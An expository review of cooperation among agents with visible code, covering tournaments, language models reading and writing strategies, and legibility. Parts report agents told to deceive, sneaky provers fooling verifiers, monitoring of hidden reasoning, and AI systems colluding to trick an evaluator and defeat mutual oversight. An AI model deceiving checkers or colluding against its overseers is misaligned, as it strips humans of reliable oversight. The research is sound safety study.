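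Making commitments conditional on each other can prevent some crashes. A driver could commit to keep going unless the other makes the same conditional commitment, in which case both give way and get 3 points each. But this driver still crashes into one who has committed unconditionally to keep going. A waiting period in which players see each other's commitments before any become binding could help. At the end, each player confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this choice depend on what the others decide. The players might then race to control the confirmations, so they would also need rules for that stage.

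An agent can also choose a rule under which its opponent does best by visibly doing its part in a fair outcome. This gives the opponent a reason to cooperate and to be easy to read, much as tit-for-tat gives an attentive opponent a reason to cooperate. The two sides still need compatible ideas of what is fair.

### Is the problem fair?

Critics object that Drescher's problem rewards a kind of algorithm rather than a choice. In Newcomb's original problem, the payoff depends only on what the agent chooses and what the predictor expects it to choose. In Drescher's version, an agent might take only box B after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, and find the box empty. A simpler agent that makes the same choice gets $1,000,000. Someone could also invent a problem that rewards only agents that choose alphabetically, and nobody would count that against other ways of deciding.

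But the predictor in Drescher's problem can respond only to what it can work out about the agent, so it isn't singling out an algorithm arbitrarily. Any partner with less computing power than the agent has the same limit. A strong agent will therefore face this problem whenever a weaker partner has to decide whether to trust it.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares decision theories by the average payoff an agent would get if someone set it to use each one. Theories that recommend taking only box B do far better if the agent's theory completely determines the prediction, while those that recommend taking both boxes do slightly better if it has no effect on the prediction. The comparison assumes that two theories lead to the same prediction if they recommend the same choice to every agent. This assumption can fail in Drescher's problem, because the predictor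 may be able to follow one theory's reasoning but not the other's.

Judging fairness by choices alone doesn't work either. Diffractor describes a predictor that works out which of two boxes a particular decision theory would take, and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10 to the player. Everyone who takes the same box gets the same payoff, so the problem looks fair, but users of that theory get at most $10 while others can get $1,000.

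Others accept the problem and argue that the strong agent is right to take both boxes once it knows box B is empty. Such an agent can still avoid making plans it later abandons. Under sophisticated choice, a standard account of planning, an agent takes its own later decisions into account, so it never plans to take only box B if it knows it will take both. It may still wish it were a different kind of agent. People who disagree about what this agent should do can therefore agree that a designer should build one that takes only box B, provided the predictor will examine the design before making its prediction.

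## What happens when agents play with their code visible?

Contestants in a 2013 tournament knew that opposing programs could read their code before choosing a move. Since then, researchers and hobbyists have run several more experiments with programs that can read or run one another. Some short programs did well, but usually not because they were easy to understand.

### The 2013 tournament

Alex Mennen organized the tournament on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss decision theory and AI. Each contestant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. Every program played every other program for one round. Defecting against a cooperator earned 3 points, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1, and cooperating against a defector 0. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored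 as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had defected.

According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), Margaret Sy's program won the 21-entry tournament with 39 points, and the next two scored 38 and 36. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose moves at random. Sy's program defected about 80% of the time. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) takes this result as a sign of how fragile program analysis was.

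But with only one round per pair, luck had a large effect. Three of the submitted programs always cooperated, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28 points. A reader ran the tournament another 100 times and got a different order at the top.

| Author | What the program did | Points in the tournament | Average in the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with the unconditional cooperators, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
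| selbram | Ran the opponent and applied an extra test, but in practice always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Ran the opponent and looked for weaknesses | 34 | 34.4 |

Quinn's program would pass TitForTatBot's test because it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but it defected against everyone else. The nine-second wait was meant to make opponents that ran the program more than once exceed their time limit and lose a point.

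Four programs were much longer than the rest. They finished second, fourth, fifth and fourteenth in the reruns, so analyzing the opponent worked better than the original result suggests. The program in fourteenth place had a bug that made it crash whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code. Selbram's program, which finished second, was meant to cooperate with opponents that simulated it properly, but none met its conditions. A one-instruction program that always defected would have done almost as well. One opponent cooperated with selbram's program only because its code contained the word "quine", a term for a program that prints its own source.

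The three programs that always cooperated were easy to read, but they finished only 16th to 18th. One contestant submitted such a program expecting that others would cooperate with it but fail to cooperate with one another. It earned 2 points from each opponent that cooperated and nothing from the others, so its average of 26.1 points in the reruns means that about 13 of its 20 opponents cooperated, including some that would have cooperated with anyone. The other seven or so took advantage of it.

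Even Quinn's program averaged 1.85 points a game, less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation with everyone. One reader proposed that a future tournament let programs attach proofs about themselves for the organizers to check, so that contestants would no longer need to be good at analyzing code.

### Running the opponent instead of reading it

The successor tournament in 2014 hid the source code. Programs could instead run their opponents, starting from any history of moves. Eleven programs played games of 100 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. After every program had played every other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until one program won or several tied. The organizer repeated the tournament 1,000 times.

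CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place, and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot came third. All three used simulations to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection. They mostly cooperated with opponents that would and defected against those that wouldn't. In 963 of the 1,000 tournaments, these three reached the final and cooperated with one another throughout. They behaved much like the attentive opponents in Axelrod's argument, but they could learn how an opponent would retaliate without provoking the retaliation.

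DavidMonRoBot's author deliberately made the program easy to predict. It spent only a fraction of a second on simulations, so that opponents simulating it would be less likely to run out of time. He also chose not to have it defect in the last round against opponents that ran simulations, because they could foresee the defection. He later found that this restraint had gained nothing against the opponent that had worried him most. He thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well, since few opponents were easy to exploit.

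The longest entry, Pip, had almost 500 lines and sorted opponents into many categories. It defected against copies of itself and never survived the first stage. But the shortest entry, which always defected, never survived that stage either. Among these programs, retaliating reliably and not defecting first mattered more than length.

*The Darwin Game* (2020), a later tournament on the same forum, started with 100 copies of each player's program and paired them at random in a variant of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A group of players agreed to share code that would recognize other members' programs and cooperate with them. One player, Measure, stayed out, partly because someone might find a way around the check and defect. *The Darwin Game* reports that Measure's program and the eventual winner both took an early lead by exploiting flaws in the tournament's software. The winning player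 was also wary of running other programs' code, and had his helper programs recognize one another by a handshake. The second-place program used a simple strategy designed to settle quickly into cooperation.

These contests had few entrants, who differed in skill and effort. A short program could do better than a long one because the long one had a bug, or because the short one's author had guessed correctly what others would submit.

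### Can language models read strategies?

Language models can analyze code without the special-purpose programs that contestants had to write in 2013. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, used a benchmark called SPARC to test how well models do this. A model reads the Python code of a repeated-game strategy and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The benchmark contains 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library, each between 23 and 278 lines long.

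The researchers removed the comments and then replaced the names in the code with meaningless text, so that models couldn't recognize a strategy from the names its author chose. The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on the original code and 84% after both changes. Asking models to reason step by step made a much larger difference. It raised the accuracy of Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, from 40% to 80% on the original code.

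This comparison is close to a direct test of legibility, because the disguised programs behave exactly like the originals. It suggests that descriptive names matter less to a capable reader than the time it spends on analysis. The test didn't vary the code's structure in the same way, for example by comparing short and long programs that follow the same rule.

Models were less accurate on the 85 strategies that use chance. Some of these errors may be unavoidable. A program that cooperates with 95% probability in each round has a 60% chance of cooperating in all ten, so even a model that understood the code perfectly would often mispredict a particular run.

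Judging opponents' code with 84% accuracy could be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose an agent reads each opponent's code, judges it correctly with probability *a*, and cooperates only with opponents it judges cooperative. With Axelrod's payoffs, a cooperative opponent averages 3*a* points and a defector averages 5(1 − *a*) + *a*, or 5 − 4*a*. Cooperating scores higher if *a* is above 5/7, about 71%. At 84%, a cooperator averages 2.52 points and a defector 1.64.

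But this assumes that defectors are no harder to recognize than the strategies in the benchmark, which weren't written to mislead a language model. A defector could try many versions of its code and submit one that the model misreads. SPARC also tests only whether a model can tell how a strategy treats an unconditional cooperator, so a model could answer correctly without knowing whether the strategy would punish a defection.

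### Agents that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write programs to play against each other. All the agents used Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, and each run consisted of ten rounds of rewriting. In every round of rewriting, an agent did the following:

1. It studied the earlier results and the opponent's previous program.
2. It described a new strategy in words and turned it into a Python program.
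3. Its program played ten rounds of a game against the opponent's new program, and each program could read the other's code as it ran.

The agents played either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. The researchers ran each pairing of agents ten times.

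In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler with each rewrite, as measured by the number of paths through the code and an estimate of the effort needed to understand it. In the Coin Game, both measures rose until a slight drop at the end. The researchers think the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma soon found that variants of tit-for-tat were hard to improve on, while the Coin Game required programs to plan movements around a grid.

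In both games, programs used their opponents' code most in the first round of rewriting and much less afterward. The researchers measured this by tracing how information from the opponent's code passed through each program. The agents were still responding to one another. The researchers used GPT-4o as a judge, and it found no link to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9% of the later programs. The agents had started reading their opponents' code between games and writing programs that responded to the opponents' moves.

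The trend toward simpler code in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence that simplicity helps when code is visible. Each game lasted ten rounds, so a program could respond to earlier moves, as tit-for-tat does. In a game played once, it could respond only to the other program's code. Kimi-K2's training data probably also included a lot about tit-for-tat. And the agents may have chosen simple programs because those programs scored well, whether or not opponents found them easier to understand.

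### Agents told to deceive

The researchers gave each agent one of three goals: only to maximize its own score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to mislead its opponents when that would help. In the prompt for the deceptive agents, they reminded the agents that opponents would see their code and suggested using its logic or presentation to mislead.

The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that often wrote code designed to mislead. But they didn't score much better than the agents they played. All three kinds of agent did best when paired with a cooperative one. The cooperative agents lost only a few points to the other two kinds, because they often added defenses against whatever the opponent had tried last.

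Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to calculate how a mixed population would change if the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximized their score took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, even though deception brought little advantage in individual games.

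These results come from one model, two games and ten runs per pairing. The agents also met the same opponent repeatedly and could repair their programs after each loss. Someone who submits a program only once, as in Tennenholtz's game, cannot recover after being deceived.

### Language models as interpreters

An agent can also use a language model to interpret other agents' strategies. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted learning agents to respond directly to one another's policies, the rules that determine their actions. This is impractical when the policies are neural networks, because one network can't readily interpret another's millions of weights. The researchers therefore wrote each policy as ordinary code and used a language model to read it.

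Their method improves one agent's policy at a time. The language model reads the opponents' code, which stays fixed, and writes a program that should do well against it. The researchers run the program, and the model revises it using the game scores and the results of tests that check whether the code works. The method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents on a grid have to work together to collect food.

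Lin and colleagues describe the language model as an approximate interpreter. It can recognize without a formal proof that two differently written programs do the same thing, which a copy-checking program can't. But the model can be wrong, so an agent that relies on it lacks the proof-searching cooperator's guarantee against exploitation. The tasks do little to test this weakness, because players who want to coordinate have little reason to write code that misleads the other side's model.

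*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* uses no code. Players write their strategies in prose, and a language model interprets them. The paper argues that when a language model does all the analysis, writing the strategy as a program adds nothing. Two strategies with similar rules for conditional cooperation can then recognize each other even if their wording differs. A short, plain statement might be the easiest strategy to understand in such a game, but its meaning depends on the model that reads it, and both players have to expect the same interpretation.

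### A population of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues chose the programs in their population study themselves and proved how each pair would play, so writing skill plays no part in the results. Their main set contains eight programs: the unconditional cooperator and defector, the proof-searching cooperator, CupodBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, DBot and EBot, which exploits unconditional cooperators but cooperates with itself. The payoffs were 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating against a defector.

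They looked for equilibria in which each player chooses a program, possibly at random, and found three connected groups.

| Group | Chance of mutual cooperation | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 0% | 0 |

The partly cooperative group has one equilibrium, in which both players choose the unconditional cooperator half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time.

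The proof-searching cooperator is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players choose it at least one ninth of the time. Suppose a player chooses the unconditional cooperator with probability *c*, TitForTatBot with probability *t*, and otherwise the proof-searching cooperator. An opponent that always defects earns 3*c*, and OBot earns 2*c* + 3*t*. In equilibrium, neither can earn more than the 2 points from cooperating, so *c* + *t* is greatest when *c* is 2/3 and *t* is 2/9. That leaves at least 1/9 for the proof-searching cooperator.

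To find out which equilibrium a population would reach, the researchers started with random mixtures of the eight programs and let those with above-average payoffs become more common. Every population they simulated ended in full cooperation. In some, only the proof-searching cooperator survived. In most, it shared the population with unconditional cooperators and TitForTatBots. These three cooperate with one another, so they earn the same payoff. However, they differ in how well each would resist newcomers if it were the only program in the population.

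| Population | Programs that would earn more than its members |
|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | The unconditional defector, DBot and EBot |
| TitForTatBots | OBot |
| Proof-searching cooperators | None |

The simplest cooperative program can therefore make up as much as two thirds of a stable mixture, but only if enough of the other programs check their opponents. The simulations also don't penalize programs for the computation they use to search for proofs. Such a penalty could erode these checks, as it erodes tit-for-tat's retaliation.

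The result depends somewhat on the choice of programs. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the study with three other sets. Every population reached full cooperation with two of these sets, and 97.5% did with the third, which had ten programs. Some outcomes also depend on whether a short proof can establish that a search has failed, which is an open question. The main results assume that no short proof can. If one can, 95.9% of populations from the original eight programs reach full cooperation.

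These results are not evidence that shorter code helps agents cooperate. The researchers determined the outcomes for sufficiently high proof limits, so a program gained nothing by being quicker to verify. They also compared programs that follow different rules, rather than shorter and longer versions of the same rule.

### Showing only part of the opponent's identity

In a second set of experiments, each program received a list of possible opponents, with a probability for each, instead of its opponent's exact identity. It worked out which of them it would cooperate with if their identity were certain, added up their probabilities, and cooperated if the total reached a set caution threshold.

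For example, suppose the proof-searching cooperator has a caution level of 0.8. It is told that its opponent is a copy of itself with probability 50%, TitForTatBot with probability 35% and an unconditional defector with probability 15%. It can prove that the first two will cooperate, and their combined probability of 85% exceeds its caution level, so it cooperates. If the opponent turns out to be the defector, the cooperator loses a point, so partial information removes its guarantee against exploitation.

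Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In one version, programs that behaved similarly were hard to tell apart, and in the other, programs with similar code were.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution level of 0.8 and information about behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behavior and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling. If short proofs of failed searches exist,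 full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

The researchers regard this as a warning, because AI developers sometimes rely on AI systems to check one another. In debate, for example, two systems point out flaws in each other's arguments for a human judge. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer that neither does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means colluding against the people who oversee them. Duclaux and colleagues mention a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents reportedly worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others.

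They expect greater transparency to increase collusion among advanced language models too, although their experiments used only small programs with fixed rules. Developers who want AI systems to monitor one another may therefore have to limit what those systems can learn about each other, while making sure the people in charge can still understand them.

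## How much sophistication must an agent give up to be legible?

In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, checking took no time or money, so programs lost nothing by being hard to verify. When checking does take time or money, a partner may defect against a complicated agent rather than check it. The agent then has to weigh the gains from sophistication against the lost cooperation.

### What a partner will pay to check

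Suppose a partner thinks there is a probability *q* that an agent's program is a conditional cooperator, and that otherwise it always defects. Checking the program costs the partner *k* points. A partner that checks can cooperate with the conditional cooperator and defect against the defector, so it expects

3*q* + (1 − *q*) − *k* = 1 + 2*q* − *k*.

A partner that defects without checking gets 1 point, because a conditional cooperator reads its program and defects too. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if *k*, the points spent on it, is less than 2*q*, where *q* is the chance of cooperation. A partner that sees a 4% chance will spend up to 0.08 points, and one that sees a 25% chance will spend up to 0.5.

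The partner could also cooperate without checking, but this earns it nothing if the agent, like PrudentBot, defects against programs that would cooperate with a defector. Against a more tolerant agent, the partner would earn 3*q* by cooperating without checking, and it would check only if *k* were also below 1 − *q*. A partner that was 95% sure of such an agent would skip the check if *k* were above 0.05 points.

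### The best level of sophistication

Suppose the agent can now choose how sophisticated to be. Sophistication raises its payoff when both sides cooperate to 3 + *g*, but also makes its program harder to check. Suppose too that checking takes *k* = *g*²/2 points from the partner's payoff, so each further increase in *g* raises *k* by more than the last. (In Rubinstein's model, complexity instead lowered the payoff of the player who used the machine.)

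The agent's best choice is the most sophisticated program that the partner will still check. At that point *g*²/2 = 2*q*, so *g* = 2√*q*. If the program is any more sophisticated, the partner stops checking and the agent's payoff drops from 3 + *g* to 1.

The agent can raise *g* further if it contributes the points that the partner won't give up for the check. A small increase in *g* then adds *g* times as much to the agent's contribution as to its payoff before that contribution is subtracted, so the agent should stop at *g* = 1. When *q* is 4%, the check at *g* = 1 takes 0.5 points, 0.08 from the partner and 0.42 from the agent, and the agent ends up with 3.58 points instead of 3.40. The table gives the agent's payoff in each case, and again with checks that take half as many points.

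| Partner's belief, *q* | Partner pays for the check | Agent pays the shortfall | Partner pays, half cost | Agent pays the shortfall, half cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.20 | 3.52 | 3.28 | 4.02 |
| 4% | 3.40 | 3.58 | 3.57 | 4.08 |
| 25% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| 64% | 4.60 | 4.60 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

Taking on the work of verification helps most when the partner is suspicious. The offer may also make the partner less suspicious, since a defector gains nothing by helping with a check that will expose it. One way for the agent to take on this work is to provide a certificate, which also reduces the total work.

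An agent rarely knows exactly how much a partner trusts it. Suppose it meets many partners whose values of *q* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A share 1 − *k*/2 of them will check, so the agent averages 1 + (1 − *k*/2)(2 + *g*) points. It does best with *g* = 2/3, when 89% of partners check and it averages 3.37 points. If it compensated partners for every check, it would choose *g* = 1 and average 3.50 points.

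Better verification tools can make agents harder to verify, because agents respond by using more complex programs. If checking a given program takes half as many points, the agent raises *g* to about 1.10 and averages 3.63 points. Checking its new program then takes 0.30 points, up from 0.22, and only 85% of partners check.

These numbers depend on how fast *k* rises with sophistication. If *k* doubled with each step, halving the effort of checking would allow the agent only one more step. A partner that shares in the gains will also tolerate more complexity. If sophistication adds *g* to both players' payoffs, the partner checks whenever *k* is below *q*(2 + *g*). Sharing the gains raises the agent's best *g* from 1.60 to 2.36 when *q* is 64%, but only from 0.40 to 0.44 when *q* is 4%.

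### Training models to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues measured a related loss in language models, where a weaker checker has to judge whether a solution is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), they trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging whether the solutions were right.

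Their alternative was to train the model, which they call the prover, together with a much smaller verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to convince the verifier. Half the time its task was to be helpful and write a correct solution, and half the time it was to be sneaky and write an incorrect one.

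By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as those the model had written before training, and the model had become much more accurate. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy of the legible model at 60% and that of the model trained only for correctness at 80%, so the legible model gave a quarter fewer correct answers.

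Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method exaggerated the loss because the model had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. Kim and Lee separated the two tasks by training a solver only for correctness, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time on its own and 56.9% with the translator. A model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs was right only 22.3% of the time.

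This suggests the tax can almost disappear when an agent solves a problem first and explains the solution afterward. The evidence is limited, though, because Kim and Lee used a small, old model and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the 22.3% may be so low partly because the model had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

A translator also gives less assurance about an agent than about a math answer. A solution's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found it, but a partner wants to know what the agent will do. A clear account of the agent's reasoning helps little with that unless something makes the agent act on it.

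### Does the loss grow with ability?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models part of the reasoning from 12 stronger models and measured how often the weak models could then reach the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be both accurate and legible. Short reasoning wasn't always legible either, since Magistral-Small wrote some of the shortest and ranked last.

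A developer can also make an agent more legible by using more computing time. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a monitor could predict a model's behavior, for example from its written reasoning. A smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a large model that reasoned briefly, and nearly as capable, but it took more computation to run.

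Some unreadable reasoning seems to be useful. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that models such as DeepSeek's R1 mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, and that cutting the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility reduced accuracy by 53%. But this test cut the reasoning off instead of rewriting it clearly, so it doesn't show how well a readable version would have worked.

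The relationship also varies between models and tasks. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that more capable versions of one small model were easier to monitor in math but often harder in other subjects, while more capable versions of another model were harder to monitor in math. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their final output. This made monitoring easier in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

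Frontier models are still becoming harder to monitor. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, these include contest problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.

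### Readable policies against neural networks

Comparisons of whole policies are closer to the program game, because the reader has to predict actions instead of checking an answer. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 smaller policies to imitate neural networks that were already good at simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. Some of the smaller policies were decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Others were linear formulas or very small neural networks.

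The researchers translated the policies into plain Python, without loops or hidden operations, to compare them fairly. They measured how long each policy took to choose an action and how much space its code took up. Trees chose actions quickly because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but a small network could have shorter code than a tree.

| Task | Numbers describing the situation | Result for the small policies |
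|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 8 | Simplifying the policy, up to a point, lost nothing |
| Pong | 20 | Some fairly simple policies solved it, and the more complex ones did not |
| Seaquest (a submarine game) | 180 | None solved it |

The small policies almost always matched the experts on the simple control tasks but fell short on average on the robots and Atari games. The number of variables describing the situation best predicted how simple a good policy could be. No type of policy was best everywhere. A small neural network offered the best compromise in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. The policies failed in Seaquest, but Kohler and colleagues tried only small ones that learned by imitation, so another readable policy might still solve it.

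They also measured verification time directly for the small networks. For LunarLander, a useful question would be whether the policy ever pushes the craft downward near the ground. They generated 500 random questions of this general kind for each task and timed a program that proved the answers. The time fell exponentially as the networks became simpler, which suggests that *k* may rise much faster with sophistication than *g*²/2. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on this work by removing branches from such trees and retesting each smaller tree, so a designer can see which branches affect performance.

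### Where a simple rule is enough

Whether a complex agent should simplify depends on how much it would lose by doing so. In the checking model, a simple program that everyone checks earns 3 points. A sophisticated one earns 3 + *g* from partners that check it and 1 from the rest, so it does better only if more than 2/(2 + *g*) of partners check it.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain from sophistication, *g*, is small. In Harper and colleagues' tournament, the winning 64-entry table averaged only 0.06 points a move more than a strategy with four probabilities. If sophistication gained a program-game agent the same amount, the agent would need at least 97% of partners to keep checking it, so it would have little reason to take that risk.

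In a game like Seaquest, a simple policy may achieve very little. If a more sophisticated policy adds 4 points, it is worth using even when nearly two thirds of partners refuse to check it. The language-model agents that wrote simpler programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and more complex ones for the Coin Game were adapting to a similar difference in how much sophistication helps.

But a difficult game doesn't always require a program that is hard to check. In the Coin Game, planning a route around the grid is complicated, but cooperating can be as simple as leaving the other player's coins alone. An agent could put its route planner behind a guard that blocks any move onto those coins as long as the partner does the same. Improving the planner would then raise *g* without raising *k*, and the agent would give up only the moves the guard forbids. This works less well if cooperation requires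 judgment, as when two agents agree to divide work fairly but can't say in advance what would be fair.

### Readable to exploiters

An exploiter can read published code as easily as a partner can. Suppose an agent's check has a flaw that lets some opponents defect against it while it cooperates. If a share *x* of its opponents exploit the flaw and the rest cooperate, the agent averages 3(1 − *x*) points. If it hides its code, nobody can verify it, and it gets 1 point from everyone. Publishing is therefore better if fewer than two thirds of its opponents exploit the flaw.

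This result depends on the worst payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma being 0 points. If an exploiter could empty the agent's bank account and leave it with −97 points, the agent's average would be 3 − 100*x*, and hiding the code would be better once *x* exceeded 2%. So an agent that controls valuable assets has good reason to worry about publishing its code, even if nearly everyone who reads it is honest.

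The danger of publishing an agent's code depends on what the code lets opponents do. A proof-searching cooperator with a sound proof system can publish its code safely, because no opponent can get it to cooperate and then defect against it. TitForTatBot can't, because OBot passes its test and then defects. A proof that rules out exploitation therefore reassures the agent's partners and also protects the agent, but only from the kinds of exploitation the proof covers.

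Checkers can be exploited too. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions with increasingly subtle errors, and contractors seemed to get worse at spotting them, although that part of the study had design flaws. Larger verifiers were generally harder to fool, but a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. This problem is worse in a program game because an opponent can run the checker's code and revise its own program until that program passes.

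### Keeping secrets while proving a promise

Code can also contain information its owner would rather keep private. Suppose a seller's agent will accept any price of at least €60, and a buyer would pay up to €100. If neither knows the other's limit and they settle on €80, each gains €20. A buyer who reads the seller's code can offer €60 and keep the whole gain of €40.

The buyer needs to know whether the seller's agent will send the goods after it receives the money, but not the lowest price the seller would accept. The seller could store that price limit as private data and publish only the code that handles delivery, with a proof that this code works for every possible limit. The buyer could then verify the promise without learning anything that would help in bargaining. The proof would also have to show that the private data can't change the delivery rule, because otherwise the seller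 could hide an instruction to cheat in that data.

Interactive proofs offer another way to separate verification from disclosure. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept the claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to people questioning language models. Earlier work by the same researchers extended their approach to zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true, but its guarantees assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds of questioning. Real verifiers make mistakes, and a prover can learn from one round what to say in the next.

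Sometimes an agent needs to hide its next move but can safely reveal its rule. For example, a program that plays matching pennies at random still breaks even on average against an opponent that has read its code, as long as it keeps the random number private until both players have moved.
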